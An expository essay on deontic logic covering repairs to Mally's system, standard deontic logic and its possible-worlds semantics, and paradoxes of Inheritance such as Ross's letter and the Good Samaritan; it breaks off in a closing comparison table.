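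Dagfinn Føllesdal and Risto Hilpinen suggested in 1981 that some form of strict implication would be more suitable. A strictly implies B when it is impossible for A to be true and B false. Even if the town hall is on fire, John's being in jail does not strictly imply that it is. But a necessary truth cannot be false, so everything strictly implies it. The proof of A → OA from Laws I and III needs nothing more than this, and Lokhorst and Goble confirm that it still works in all the usual logics of strict implication.

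*Relevance logic* goes further, allowing "if A, then B" only when A has some bearing on B, roughly meaning that one could use A to derive B. The truth of A is no longer enough to show that U implies A, and "OA implies A" no longer implies that A implies A. Lokhorst (1999), in *Ernst Mally's Deontik (1926)*, added Mally's laws to a well-known logic of this kind, and neither half of the collapse followed. The result resembles a system that Alan Ross Anderson had proposed in the 1960s, in which A ought to be the case if and only if its absence implies something forbidden.

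Lokhorst and Goble tested how faithful the new system is to Mally by counting the formulas he had found plausible that it fails to prove, and those he had found strange that it proves. They found twelve mismatches. The system fails to prove eleven plausible formulas, and it still proves one strange theorem, that what is unconditionally forbidden requires a contradiction.

Judged by the number of mismatches, this is only a small improvement on Mally's original system, which has thirteen, one for each theorem he found strange. But the count is a poor measure of quality, because one of the eleven losses is "A requires A", which is the unwanted A → OA that Mally had failed to recognise. The relevance version is better because it lacks this theorem. It also doesn't avoid the strange theorems for Mally's reasons, since he never complained about a lack of relevance.

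Lokhorst did not defend the system as a theory of obligation, because it shares most of the problems of Anderson's logic. Standefer (2026) continues work on the approach in *Relevant Deontic Logic Reconsidered*, criticising Goble's later proposals and offering other minimal systems in their place.

Intuitionistic logic blocks only half of the collapse, the inference from OA to A. Intuitionists do not accept that every sentence is either true or false, and they do not allow the step from ¬¬A to A. The proof that OA implies A needs that step. Assuming both OA and ¬A leads to a contradiction, which shows only that OA implies ¬¬A. A classical logician can then infer A, but an intuitionist cannot.

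In *An Intuitionistic Reformulation of Mally's Deontic Logic* (Lokhorst, 2013), "A ought to be" (OA) is equivalent to ¬¬A. Almost all of Mally's theorems survive, including the unwanted claim that what is, ought to be. The proof of that claim never needs the step that intuitionistic logic forbids. If "A is permitted" means ¬O¬A, permission also becomes the same as obligation, because ¬O¬A amounts to four negations in front of A, which in intuitionistic logic is equivalent to two.

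Lokhorst himself calls the system unacceptable as a deontic logic. But it is useful as a "lax logic", the kind computer scientists use to check hardware designs, where O means roughly "correct, subject to certain constraints".

The 2013 system has an odd theorem, O(A ∨ ¬A), which Mally never mentioned. *An Alternative Intuitionistic Version of Mally's Deontic Logic* (Lokhorst, 2016) presents a later version without it. In that version, "ought" can no longer be defined as a double negation, so it has some meaning of its own. But A → OA is still a theorem, and that is reason enough to reject the system as an account of duty.

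### Changing the laws

The other way to repair the system is to keep classical logic and change the laws. Lokhorst and Goble turn Law I from an axiom into a rule of inference. Mally's axiom lets us infer "A requires C" from "A requires B" whenever B → C happens to be true. The rule lets us do so only when B → C is provable.

Under this rule, nothing follows about whether John ought to die. It may be true that he will die if he is in jail, but this cannot be proved by logic alone. The rule also blocks the earlier proof that every fact ought to be, because that proof needed U → A, which is true when A is true but is not a theorem.

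A similar restriction comes from a much older source, Mīmāṃsā, a school of Indian philosophy that interprets the commands of the Vedas. Its scholars held that if accomplishing X presupposes accomplishing Y, then an obligation to do X also prescribes Y. *Mīmāṃsā deontic logic* (2017) translates this into a law much like Mally's Law I, but with "necessarily" in front of the implication, so that accidental correlations do not count.

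Restricting Law I is not enough, because the proof through O(A → A) uses only a provable implication. A → OA still follows if Law III stays as Mally understood it, so Law III must be addressed too. There are two proposals for doing so.

- Lokhorst and Goble keep the law but give up Mally's definition of "A requires B" as A → OB. They treat "requires" as a basic notion and define "A ought to be" as "a tautology requires A". Law III then amounts to an explanation of "requires": for A to require B is for it to be obligatory that if A, then B. Nobody can use it any longer to get from O(A → A) to A → OA.
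- Centrone keeps Mally's definition and drops Law III altogether.

Both proposals produce nearly the same system. Lokhorst and Goble's is standard deontic logic, the reference system of the field, plus the axiom that U ought to be. Centrone's has the same theorems as standard deontic logic if we read U as a tautology.

Lokhorst and Goble's system fits Mally's expectations less well than the relevance version does, with twenty mismatches. It loses ten formulas he found plausible, including three of his own laws as he wrote them in terms of "ought". It also loses the theorem that if it ought to be that A ought to be, then A ought to be. It keeps ten theorems he found strange, such as that a tautology ought to be. These are now harmless, because without the original Law I we can't get from "a tautology ought to be" to "the facts ought to be". The system also suits Mally's general outlook better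 than the relevance version does, since he did not object to classical logic.

Historians of the subject have often mentioned Mally only as a curiosity, and one wrote in 2001 that his naivety was astonishing. Lokhorst and Goble reply that it is only a small step from his system to modern ones. That is true formally, but the step required distinguishing what happens to follow from what logic guarantees, and Mally did not take it even with thirteen strange theorems in front of him.

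Even with that distinction, some unwelcome consequences remain. The implication in the case of the sick father is logical, so the rule that avoids an obligation for the thief to die would still make it obligatory for the father to be ill.

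## What laws does standard deontic logic lay down?

Standard deontic logic (SDL) adds three laws about "ought" to propositional logic. Together they imply that if something ought to be, everything it logically implies ought to be too. An "if p then q" that merely happens to be true isn't enough to make q obligatory when p is, so the system avoids Mally's collapse.

### From kinds of act to propositions

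In 1951, von Wright compared obligation with several other families of concepts, including necessity and possibility, knowledge, and "all" and "some". He found that permission behaves like possibility when combined with "or". For example, speaking loudly or smoking is permitted in a reading room if and only if at least one of the two is permitted.

This law gave von Wright a mechanical test for other laws. Given two acts, A and B, a person can do both, only A, only B, or neither. Once we know which of these four combinations are permitted, we can work out whether any act built from A and B is permitted, forbidden or obligatory. Von Wright allowed every pattern of permitted and forbidden combinations except the one in which all four are forbidden, which leaves fifteen. A formula about A and B is a law if it is true in all fifteen.

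His law of commitment, (OA & O(A → B)) → OB, passes the test. If A is obligatory, doing only B and doing neither are both forbidden. If A commits us to B, doing A without B is forbidden. Only doing both can then be permitted, so B is obligatory.

The letters in von Wright's system stood for kinds of act, such as theft, and not for sentences. "Theft is forbidden" makes sense, but "if theft, then theft is forbidden" does not, so the system had no formulas that mixed acts with duties. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Deontic Logic* points out, the system could not even express that someone had violated an obligation.

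Hilpinen and McNamara describe two changes that turned this system into SDL. Between 1955 and 1957, Arthur Prior, Alan Ross Anderson, Stig Kanger and Jaakko Hintikka applied the operators to propositions, as Mally had done. Logicians also added a rule that whatever is provable is obligatory, which von Wright had rejected. Von Wright soon accepted propositions himself, and in *Deontic Logics* (1967) he restated his old laws with propositional letters and suggested that Op could also mean "it is obligatory to see to it that p".

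SDL is standard mainly in the sense that logicians compare other systems with it. The name misleadingly suggests that researchers accept all its laws. Hilpinen and McNamara think that most reject at least one of them on some prominent reading of O.

### The axioms

SDL contains all of propositional logic, including modus ponens, and adds two axioms and a rule.

| Law | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
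| Distribution | O(p → q) → (Op → Oq) | If a conditional ought to be true and its antecedent ought to be true, its consequent ought to be true |
| No conflicts | Op → ¬O¬p | If p ought to be, it is not the case that not-p ought to be |
| Necessitation | If p is a theorem, Op is a theorem | Whatever is provable is obligatory |

Distribution is von Wright's law of commitment in a slightly different form. Necessitation applies only to theorems, though it is easy to confuse with p → Op, which is half of Mally's collapse. "It is raining" is not a theorem even when it is true, so the rule does not make the rain obligatory.

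Inheritance follows in two lines. Suppose that p → q is a theorem.

1. O(p → q), by Necessitation.
2. Op → Oq, by Distribution.

Since p & q implies p, anyone who ought to come and help ought to come. We can also combine duties, by the law (Op & Oq) → O(p & q). The proof starts from the theorem p → (q → (p & q)). Inheritance gives Op → O(q → (p & q)), and Distribution then gives Op → (Oq → O(p & q)).

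Critics often want to reject one part of SDL and keep the rest. The encyclopedia's supplement therefore gives an equivalent version with five smaller laws:

- If p & q ought to be, then p ought to be and q ought to be.
- If p ought to be and q ought to be, then p & q ought to be.
- No contradiction ought to be.
- Every tautology ought to be.
- If p and q are provably equivalent, one ought to be if and only if the other ought to be.

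### Possible worlds

A possible world is a complete way things could be. Every sentence is either true or false in it, and "not", "and" and "if" follow their truth tables. One possible world is the actual one.

Roughly, something is necessary if it is true in every possible world. For obligation, we look only at the acceptable worlds, those where everything is as it ought to be. Op is true in a world if p is true in *all* the worlds acceptable from there, and Pp is true if p is true in *some* of them. We say "acceptable from there" because duties differ between worlds. For example, Jane has no duty to return a car in a world where she never borrowed one.

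Hintikka and Kanger were among the first to interpret obligation in this way, in 1957. Logicians often call the method Kripke semantics, after Saul Kripke, who developed it for modal logic in general. It also fills a gap in von Wright's system, whose four combinations of acts were rather like small worlds. In his tables, von Wright took it as given which combinations were permitted, whereas here the acceptability relation determines this.

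Here is a model with three worlds. Let r stand for "the car is back by noon", f for "the car is fully charged", and h for "the town hall is on fire". Worlds 2 and 3 are acceptable from all three worlds, and World 1 is acceptable from none.

| World | r | f | h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (actual) | false | false | false |
| 2 | true | true | false |
| 3 | true | false | false |

In World 1, Or is true, because the car is back by noon in both acceptable worlds. Of is false, because the car isn't fully charged in World 3, and O¬f is false, because it is fully charged in World 2. Charging the car fully is therefore optional. Since r is false in World 1, the borrower has violated the duty to return the car by noon.

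Mally's laws make such a violation impossible, but SDL allows it. In World 1, r ought to be true but is not, so Or → r is false. The car is not back, but it is false that it ought not to be back, so ¬r → O¬r is false too. So neither half of the collapse can be a theorem of SDL, provided that SDL's theorems are true in every world of every model like this one.

Distribution holds because if p → q and p are both true in every acceptable world, then q is too. Necessitation holds because a theorem is true in every world, including every acceptable one.

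The law against conflicts needs the extra condition that every world has at least one world acceptable from it, which logicians call *seriality*. Suppose Op and O¬p were both true at some world. Then p and ¬p would both be true in every world acceptable from it. Since p and ¬p can't both be true in any world, no world would be acceptable from it, which seriality rules out.

Without seriality, there could be a world from which no world is acceptable. Any p would then hold in every acceptable world, just as it is trivially true that everyone in an empty room is asleep, so everything would be obligatory and nothing permitted. Von Wright had considered this possibility when he asked whether every way of acting could be forbidden. He noticed that the logic of "all" and "some" allows a similar case, since the universe might be empty, but he ruled it out for obligation. Seriality builds this decision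 into the model, but it doesn't show that people never have conflicting duties.

### When one "ought" follows from another

In SDL, Oq follows from Op if p logically implies q. q is then true in every world where p is true, so if p is true in every acceptable world, q is too.

If p → q merely happens to be true, it does not follow from "p ought to be" that q ought to be. The actual world may not be an acceptable one, so a material conditional that is true there may be false in the acceptable worlds. In World 1, "if the car is back by noon, the town hall is on fire" (r → h) is true because the car isn't back. The car ought to be back, so Mally's Law I would make the fire obligatory. In standard deontic logic, it is not the case that the town hall ought to be on fire, because it isn't on fire in World 2 or World 3.

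Mally's Law III, which made A → OB equivalent to O(A → B), also fails in this model. The conditional f → Oh is true in World 1 because the car is not fully charged there. But O(f → h) is false because in World 2 the car is fully charged and there is no fire.

When one act doesn't logically imply another, a second obligation can still connect them. Returning a car, for example, doesn't logically imply leaving the keys at the desk. But if the car ought to be back, and it ought to be that the keys are at the desk if the car is back, then by Distribution the keys ought to be at the desk.

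The inferences about returning the car and about the sick father are still valid under inheritance. One of the main disputes about SDL is whether inheritance should be a law.

Some logicians think SDL is too weak because it cannot prove O(Op → p), which means roughly that obligations ought to be fulfilled. The encyclopedia's supplement shows why with another three-world model. Only world j is acceptable from world i, and only world k is acceptable from j. If p is false in j and true in k, then p ought to be true in j but isn't. The only world acceptable from i therefore contains an unfulfilled obligation. Those who find this absurd can require every acceptable world to be acceptable from itself, which makes O(Op → p) valid. Worlds 2 and 3 in the car model already meet this requirement.

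We can also rank worlds from better to worse and call the best ones acceptable, as long as there is always a best one. This produces the same laws, but the ranking helps with duties that arise after someone has broken another duty.

### Reducing "ought" to "necessarily"

Kanger and Anderson independently found a way to define obligation in terms of necessity. Let □p mean "necessarily p" and ◇p "possibly p". In Kanger's version, d stands for "all normative demands are met", and obligation is defined as follows:

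Op = □(d → p)

Returning the car, for example, is obligatory if it is impossible to meet all the demands without returning it. The only assumption about d, the proposition that all the demands are met, is that it is possible (◇d). Leibniz's definition of the obligatory as what is necessary for a good person has the same structure.

SDL's laws now follow from elementary laws about necessity.

- **Distribution.** If meeting all demands necessarily involves both p → q and p, it necessarily involves q.
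- **Necessitation.** If p is provable, it is true in every possible case, including those where all demands are met.
- **No conflicts.** If meeting all demands necessarily involved both p and ¬p, it would be impossible to meet them, which contradicts ◇d.

In the weakest of the usual logics of necessity, this definition yields exactly the theorems of SDL, as far as formulas about O alone are concerned. It also yields theorems that SDL cannot express, because they contain □, ◇ or d:

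| Theorem | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Od | It ought to be that all demands are met |
| Op → ◇p | Whatever is obligatory is possible |
| □p → Op | Whatever is necessary is obligatory |
| □(p → q) → (Op → Oq) | If p ought to be, whatever p necessarily brings with it ought to be |

In standard deontic logic, every obligation can be met. By assumption, there is a possible case where all demands are met. If p is obligatory, p is true in that case, so p is possible.

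Logicians often call this theorem "Kant's Law", after the principle that "ought" implies "can". Hilpinen and McNamara point out that Kant's principle is about what an agent is able to do, whereas the theorem only says that p is possible. If "possible" means logically possible, the theorem is hard to dispute. Romeo has no obligation to square the circle, even if he promises Juliet that he will. But suppose someone owes you ten dollars and has just gambled away all their money. If "possible" means possible given their finances, they cannot pay tonight, and the theorem implies that they have no obligation to. In 1981, Richmond Thomason suggested distinguishing between deciding what to do now and judging how things stand. When we judge the debtor, we can take into account options they once had and threw away.

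The kind of necessity □ stands for also matters for the last theorem in the table. Suppose John, the sick thief in the counterexample to Mally's Law I, physically cannot survive in jail. If □ means physical necessity and John ought to be in jail, then by that theorem he ought to die. The reduction avoids this conclusion only if □ means a stricter kind of necessity.

Leibniz, Kanger and Anderson all had in mind a necessity that implies truth, so that □p → p. If Op is defined as □(d → p), where d means that all demands are met, this makes O(Op → p) provable. When □(d → p) is true, so is d → p, and so p is true if all demands are met. O(Op → p) is not provable in SDL, so anyone who accepts the reduction on these terms should regard SDL as too weak.

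### Is the reduction an analysis of obligation?

The reduction is formally useful, but it doesn't seem to explain what an obligation is, because the definition seems circular. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (November 2026 revision) points out that "all normative demands are met" appears to mean that all obligations are fulfilled.

We could instead read d as "circumstances are ideal". But if "ideal" means only that everyone does their duty, the definition is still circular. If it means ideal in every way, the definition makes too much obligatory. Buying dinner for the friend who lent you a car may be part of an ideal world, but it goes beyond what you owe.

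Anderson's version seems more promising. He used a constant s, which at first meant roughly that a sanction has been imposed or that someone is liable to one:

Op = □(¬p → s)

Something is obligatory if its absence necessarily brings a sanction. The assumption that the sanction is avoidable replaces ◇d. If s means "some demand has been violated", this definition is equivalent to Kanger's.

If s means actual punishment, the definition is no longer circular, but it is implausible, because many people break rules without being punished. If s means that the person is *liable* to punishment, the definition allows for these cases. But being liable to punishment may just mean that others are permitted to punish you, and permission is one of the concepts we were trying to define.

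In *Deontic Logic and the Theory of Conditions*, von Wright generalised Anderson's idea. On his account, "something ought to be" means that it is a necessary condition of something else, which he called I and deliberately left unspecified. This is perhaps the best way to understand the reduction. The proofs would work equally well if I or d stood for "the burglary succeeds". Op would then mean that the burglary requires p. The laws apply to requirements in general, so something else must determine which requirements are duties.

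The definition of d must also take time into account. A parent may have a duty to lock the front door at night, but only because people have committed thefts and murders in the past. If d means that nobody *ever* violates a demand, the cases where d is true contain no such crimes and perhaps no locked doors. The encyclopedia suggests considering only worlds that share our past and differ in their future. Then d can mean that people fulfil the obligations they have now, whatever anyone did before.

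### Must tautologies be obligatory?

Necessitation implies that it ought to be the case that it is raining or not raining. This is an odd duty, since nobody could fail to fulfil it. Von Wright left the rule out in 1951 because he could find no logical argument that a tautologous act must be obligatory. He compared this to knowledge, since a sentence can be a tautology without anyone knowing it is true.

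The encyclopedia raises the more serious objection that SDL makes "Nothing is obligatory" a contradiction, because tautologies are obligatory in every world. Yet the sentence seems to describe a real possibility, such as a time before there were any rational agents.

The usual reply is that accepting Necessitation makes very little difference. If anything is obligatory, then by Inheritance so is every tautology, since everything implies a tautology. Von Wright's own system has the same consequence. Hilpinen and McNamara conclude that Necessitation excludes only empty systems of norms, in which everything is permitted and nothing is obligatory. Many logicians thought the simpler system was worth this minor drawback. Reading O⊤, where ⊤ is any tautology, as "it ought to be that contradictions are false" also makes it sound harmless, but leaves O without an obvious connection to what people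 ought to do.

The reply works well if we already know that the code we are studying contains some duty. It is less convincing if SDL is meant to contain only truths of logic, since it is hard to see why logic alone would guarantee that there are obligations.

There are several ways to avoid obligatory tautologies. One is to change the underlying logic, as Anderson did in 1967. He defined "A is obligatory" as "not-A implies V", where V is "the violation" or "the bad thing" and "implies" belongs to relevance logic (Lokhorst 2008, *Anderson's Relevant Deontic and Eubouliatic Systems*). The negation of a tautology is a contradiction, and in relevance logic a contradiction does not imply everything, so it need not imply V, and the tautology need not be obligatory.

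Von Wright preferred to change the definition by requiring that whatever ought to be could also fail to be. This excludes tautologies, but it complicates other laws. We can no longer infer both Op and Oq from O(p & q) if either p or q is necessary, because a necessary sentence can't be obligatory.

Hilpinen and McNamara describe a simpler repair, a system they call VW in von Wright's honour. It keeps Distribution and the law that no contradiction is obligatory, but replaces Necessitation with Inheritance. In terms of worlds, Op is true if there is at least one acceptable world and p is true in all of them, so nothing is obligatory if no world is acceptable. Obligations still cannot conflict, because Op and O¬p would require p and ¬p to both be true in some acceptable world. Adding O⊤ to VW turns it back into SDL.

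## If A ought to be, ought everything A implies to be as well?

Most of SDL's inferences from one "ought" to another, including the one about the sick father, depend on Inheritance, the law that if p logically implies q, then Op implies Oq. Some consequences of this law sound false, and logicians have disagreed since the 1940s about whether they are.

### The counterexamples

Ross's letter, which he used against a logic of commands, causes the same trouble for obligations. Let m be "you mail the letter" and b "you burn it". Since m implies m ∨ b, Inheritance gives:

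Om → O(m ∨ b)

If everything an obligation implies is also obligatory, then if you ought to mail a letter, you also ought to mail it or burn it, and you can meet that second obligation by burning it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy includes an imagined excuse for doing so: "Well at least I did one required thing by burning it." Any other act could take the place of burning the letter. As Hansen points out in *The Paradoxes of Deontic Logic*, once there is a single command, even the worst behaviour satisfies infinitely many derived ones.

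Arthur Prior's Good Samaritan paradox of 1958 goes from a whole duty to one of its parts. Somebody has robbed Smith, and Jones ought to help him. Let h be "Jones helps Smith" and r "somebody has robbed Smith". The duty to help the robbed man then seems to be O(h & r), and h & r implies r, so:

O(h & r) → Or

It follows that somebody ought to have robbed Smith. This argument has the same form as the one about the sick father. Since robbery is wrong, O¬r is also true. SDL does not allow Or and O¬r together, so in this formalization a ban on robbery contradicts a duty to help its victims.

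Prior himself put the paradox in terms of prohibition. If p implies q and q is forbidden, then by Inheritance p is forbidden too. Robbery is forbidden, and helping a robbed man implies that there was a robbery, so helping him is forbidden. Paul McNamara's survey essay *Deontic Logic* also describes a version with only one person. A robber can make amends only if there was a robbery, so making amends is forbidden.

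In Lennart Åqvist's paradox of epistemic obligation (1967), a bank guard ought to know about any robbery at the bank. Let r now be "there is a robbery at the bank" and Kr "the guard knows that r". Nobody can know something that isn't true, so Kr implies r, and O(Kr) implies Or, which means that there ought to be a robbery. In the Samaritan case, one might say that r never belonged in the duty and remove it. That is harder here, because the robbery is what the guard ought to know about.

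In 1986, Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter added the case of Professor Procrastinate. He is the best-qualified person to review a book, but he hardly ever finishes anything. If he accepts the invitation, he will almost certainly never write the review, which is the worst outcome. If he declines, someone less qualified but more reliable will write it. Many people think he ought to accept and write the review, but deny that he ought to accept. Unlike the robbery of Smith, accepting is something the person with the duty can choose to do.

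### Tea or coffee

"You may have tea or coffee" normally means that you may have tea and you may have coffee, whichever you like. In SDL, however, P(t ∨ c) means only that at least one of the two is permitted. It is tempting to add the missing law:

P(p ∨ q) → (Pp & Pq)

This is the problem of *free choice permission*. Adding the law to SDL has disastrous results:

1. Pp. (This is the assumption.)
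2. P(p ∨ q), by Inheritance. If p ∨ q were forbidden, p would be forbidden too.
3. Pq, by the new law.

Since q can be anything, the new law implies that a guest who may have tea may also steal the teapot. It also implies that nothing is obligatory. If p is obligatory, it is permitted, so ¬p is also permitted, which means that p is not obligatory. But SDL proves that every tautology is obligatory, so adding the law makes the system inconsistent.

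Von Wright suggested in 1968 that "permitted" has two senses. The weak sense is "not forbidden", as in SDL. The strong sense obeys the free choice law, but step 2 fails for this sense. Dagfinn Føllesdal and Risto Hilpinen thought there was no real problem, since we can write the host's offer as Pt & Pc. That is the right formula, but it doesn't explain why "or" should mean "and" after "may". *Deontic Modality and the Semantics of Choice* (Fusco 2015) offers a single explanation for both this problem and Ross's, combining a new account of "or" with an account of "may" and "ought" in which what people ought to do can depend on what they actually do.

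### True but misleading?

Føllesdal and Hilpinen also dismissed Ross's paradox as a confusion. In their view, the inference is no stranger than the one from p to p ∨ q. If everyone in a room is Italian, "Everyone here is Italian or French" is true but misleading, because listeners expect speakers to be as informative as they can. Likewise, "you ought to mail the letter or burn it" may be true, and sound false only because it suggests that either act is acceptable. Héctor-Neri Castañeda defended Inheritance in a similar way.

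Cariani (2013), in *'Ought' and Resolution Semantics*, tests this defence. We can't deny a true sentence just because it is misleading. For example, it makes no sense to say "I doubt that everyone is Italian or French. In fact, everyone is Italian." But it does make sense to say "I doubt that Lynn ought to wear a tie or a scarf. In fact, she ought to wear a scarf." Similarly, a card player might say that under the rules you ought to follow suit or play the king of trumps. If the rules turn out to require following suit, the player can admit to having been wrong.

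Cariani also argues that "or" alone can't be the cause. Someone who concludes that Joe "must have followed suit or played the king of trumps" is not wrong if Joe did follow suit. These tests depend on how sentences sound to people, but they make it doubtful that the English "ought" obeys Inheritance.

There could still be a useful O for which OA implies OB whenever A implies B. Hansen points out that Ross's inference, from "you ought to mail the letter" to "you ought to mail the letter or burn it", is harmless if we read O as Anderson or Kanger did. On Anderson's reading, if you face a sanction for not mailing the letter, you will usually still face it if you don't burn the letter either. On Kanger's, mailing or burning the letter is necessary for meeting all the demands, because mailing it is, but it isn't sufficient, so someone who burns the letter has no excuse for not mailing it.

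Kanger's reading also handles an example from the legal philosopher Ota Weinberger. Suppose you ought to keep the window closed and play the piano. Inheritance implies that you ought to play the piano, though playing with the window open may be forbidden. This is acceptable if "you ought to play the piano" means only that playing is one of the things needed to meet the demands. But then you can't safely act on a derived "ought" without checking what else is required.

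In the Samaritan case, by contrast, nobody would have robbed Smith if everyone met every demand. On Kanger's reading, O(h & r) is therefore false, so the paradox's premise fails. But Jones does have a duty to help Smith, so we need another way to write that duty.

### A duty that depends on a wrong

Castañeda and James Tomberlin argued that the Samaritan paradox is about conditional obligation. Given that somebody has robbed Smith, Jones ought to help him. To evaluate this, we consider only worlds where the robbery has happened and ask what Jones does in the best of them, so it doesn't follow that the robbery ought to have happened.

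The linguist Paul Portner makes a similar point about grammar. In "someone ought to help John, who was injured in a robbery", the words after the comma give background and are not part of what ought to be. Cariani finds this convincing, though he rejects Inheritance for other reasons. The same explanation works for the examples of the sick father and, less obviously, the bank guard, whose duty to know about a robbery arises only if there is one.

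However, Inheritance still applies within the condition. In the best worlds where somebody has robbed Smith, somebody has robbed Smith. So if somebody has robbed Smith, it ought to be that somebody has. By the same reasoning, in an example from Cariani, if you drink a bucket of poison, you ought to drink it. We could treat such sentences as empty, like obligatory tautologies, or require that "ought" apply only when there is an alternative. Cariani doubts that this requirement is enough. Suppose that either you drink poison or a lightning strike stops you from drinking it. There is now an alternative, but the conclusion that you ought to drink the poison sounds hardly any better.

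The conditional reading also doesn't resolve the puzzles of Ross's letter or Professor Procrastinate. Procrastinate has not yet accepted the invitation, so we can't take his acceptance as given.

### What we would lose

We use Inheritance all the time without noticing. If you ought to give your pets food that isn't poisonous, you ought to give them food. Hansen gives the example of a traveller who may bring a carton of cigarettes and three quarts of liquor into the United States, and so may bring the liquor. Similarly, if stealing is forbidden, so is stealing while being a reader of Proust. Without Inheritance or something to replace it, the traveller might be allowed to bring the liquor only along with the cigarettes, and it might be unclear whether the ban on stealing applies to readers of Proust.

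Language also provides evidence for the Inheritance principle. Blumberg and Hawthorne, in *Inheritance*, discuss the sentence "Procrastinate has to accept and write, but he doesn't have to accept." It sounds like a contradiction in either order, but it should be true if Inheritance fails in this case. They note that Cariani, himself a critic of Inheritance, later admitted that its critics had said little to explain this.

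Defenders of Inheritance must instead explain why "Procrastinate ought to accept" sounds false. Kai von Fintel suggests that when we consider this sentence, we ignore the possibility that he accepts and then writes the review. Blumberg and Hawthorne reply with a version in which Procrastinate is quite likely to finish the review, but if he fails, several universities will close and thousands of academics will lose their livelihoods. It would be strange to ignore the possibility that he finishes when it is quite likely, yet the danger still counts against accepting.

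Dowell and Bronfman argue in *Flexible Contextualism, Contrastivism, Inheritance, and Iffy 'Ought's* that we can solve the puzzles without rejecting Inheritance, and that rejecting it creates new puzzles for Cariani. In related work, they suggest that "ought to accept and write" ranks the possibilities by how good the outcome is, while "ought to accept" ranks them by how well we can expect Procrastinate to do his job once he has accepted or declined. Blumberg and Hawthorne prefer a compromise in which Inheritance holds only when certain background assumptions are met.

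Another compromise is to restrict Inheritance to cases where it seems safe. Sven Danielsson proposed in 2005 that we may infer Op from O(p & q) only if q could be true without p, and p and q could both be false. If it ought to be that the door is closed and the light is on, it follows that the door ought to be closed. Ross's inference seems to fail this test, because m is equivalent to (m ∨ b) & m, and you can't mail the letter without mailing or burning it.

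Hansen shows that the paradox returns as soon as you have one more duty, for example to write another letter (c):

1. O(m & c), by combining the two duties.
2. O((m ∨ b) & ((m ∨ ¬b) & c)), because this is logically equivalent.
3. O(m ∨ b), by Danielsson's rule. You could write the other letter without mailing or burning the first, and you could also do none of these things.

The proposal fails because it still lets us replace a sentence with any logically equivalent one. If p implies q, then p is equivalent to p & q. So Op gives O(p & q), and the step from a whole duty to its parts then gives Oq. Anyone who rejects Inheritance must therefore restrict either that step or the replacement of equivalent sentences.

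### Restricting the step from wholes to parts

Jackson proposed in 1985 that p ought to be if the nearest world where p is true, meaning the one most like the actual world, is better than the nearest world where p is false. Lou Goble later developed a formal system along similar lines. In the nearest world where Procrastinate accepts, he never writes the review, so it is false that he ought to accept. The nearest world where he accepts *and* writes is better than the nearest one where he doesn't do both, so he ought to accept and write. In the Samaritan case, Jones ought to help because, given the robbery, things would be worse if he didn't. It doesn't follow that the robbery ought to have happened, since things would have been better without it.

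A related account compares expected values, which weight the value of each outcome by its probability. Suppose Procrastinate's review is worth 10, the other reviewer's is worth 6 and no review is worth 0. If he has a 10% chance of finishing, accepting has an expected value of 1 and declining has an expected value of 6, so he ought not to accept. Accepting and writing has a value of 10, which is better than not doing both, so he ought to accept and write. The account therefore gives him two duties that nobody could fulfil together.

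These accounts are less successful with Ross's letter. Cariani points out that on Jackson's view, whether "you ought to mail or burn the letter" is true depends on which you would be more likely to do. If you mail it in the nearest world where you do either, the unwanted duty remains. But our objection to the inference doesn't seem to depend on how close you are to burning the letter.

Cariani's own theory ranks the options under consideration and sets a benchmark that separates acceptable options from unacceptable ones. An act ought to be done if it covers all the best options and no option below the benchmark. It must also be possible to say whether each option is a way of doing the act. Suppose the options are to mail the letter, leave it on the desk or burn it, and only mailing is above the benchmark. You ought to mail it, but it is false that you ought to mail it or burn it, since burning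 is below the benchmark.

On Cariani's view, as long as poisoning your pets isn't among the options under consideration, you ought to feed them, even though giving them poisoned food is one way of feeding them. If someone raises poisoning as a real option, "you ought to feed your pets" becomes false. Cariani also has to give up the usual link between obligation and permission. It isn't true that you ought to mail or burn the letter, but it doesn't follow that you may do neither.

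In *Semantics for more plausible deontic logics*, Sven Ove Hansson proposes that whatever is better than something permitted is permitted. It follows that anything worse than something forbidden is also forbidden. If you ought to mail the letter, not mailing it is forbidden. For mailing or burning it to be obligatory, doing neither would have to be forbidden too. But not mailing the letter includes burning it, so leaving it on the desk may well be better than not mailing it in general. Doing neither therefore need not be forbidden. In the Samaritan case, a robbery followed by help is better than a robbery in general, so the prohibition on robbery doesn't extend to the help. These results depend on how we compare such general possibilities, and Hansson leaves open which kind of preference relation is best.

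*Neighbourhood semantics* is a more general framework. Each world has a list of sets of worlds, and Op is true at a world if the set of worlds where p is true is on that world's list. Suppose you mail the letter in World 1, burn it in World 2 and leave it on the desk in World 3, and the actual world's list contains only the set {1}.

| Sentence | Worlds where it is true | Obligatory? |
|---|---|---|
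| You mail the letter | {1} | yes |
| You mail the letter or burn it | {1, 2} | no |
| You mail the letter or you don't | {1, 2, 3} | no |

Ross's inference fails, and so does the rule that tautologies are obligatory. The only law guaranteed in every such model is that logically equivalent sentences are interchangeable, because they are true in the same worlds. We can recover other laws by adding conditions on the lists. For example, Inheritance holds again if every set that contains a listed set must also be on the list. This makes the framework useful for comparing logics, but it doesn't explain why a set is on the list.

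Goble has also developed systems that restrict Inheritance so that obligations can conflict. *Tolerating Deontic Conflicts by Restricting Inheritance* (2012) strengthens these systems to give the same results as SDL when no obligations conflict. They therefore allow Ross's inference in those cases.

### When equivalent sentences require different things

The alternative is to stop treating logically equivalent sentences as interchangeable. In *truthmaker semantics*, the meaning of a sentence depends on which states make it true, where those states include nothing irrelevant to its truth. A state of rain is enough to make "It is raining" true. "It is raining and sunny, or raining and not sunny" is true in the same possible worlds, but the states that make it true also involve sunshine or its absence.

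Kit Fine applied this idea to commands and obligations in 2018, with actions in place of states. Mailing the letter is the only action that complies exactly with "Mail the letter". Burning it also complies exactly with "Mail the letter or burn it", so the second command allows something that the first does not. Likewise, "Mail the letter and insult the postman, or mail it and don't insult him" sounds as if it allows the insult, even though it is logically equivalent to "Mail the letter".

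This approach can block Ross's inference and still let us infer that if you ought to mail the letter and pay the rent, you ought to mail the letter. It also suggests a solution to the problem of free choice permission. If permission for tea or coffee covers every action that exactly complies, it covers each drink. But permission for tea doesn't imply permission for tea or theft, so not everything becomes permitted. If we can always infer the parts of a duty from the whole, the Samaritan paradox remains, and it still needs the conditional reading or some other treatment.

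The table compares these approaches with SDL.

| Approach | "Mail it", so "mail it or burn it" | From a whole duty to its parts | Replacing equivalent sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDL | valid | valid | valid |
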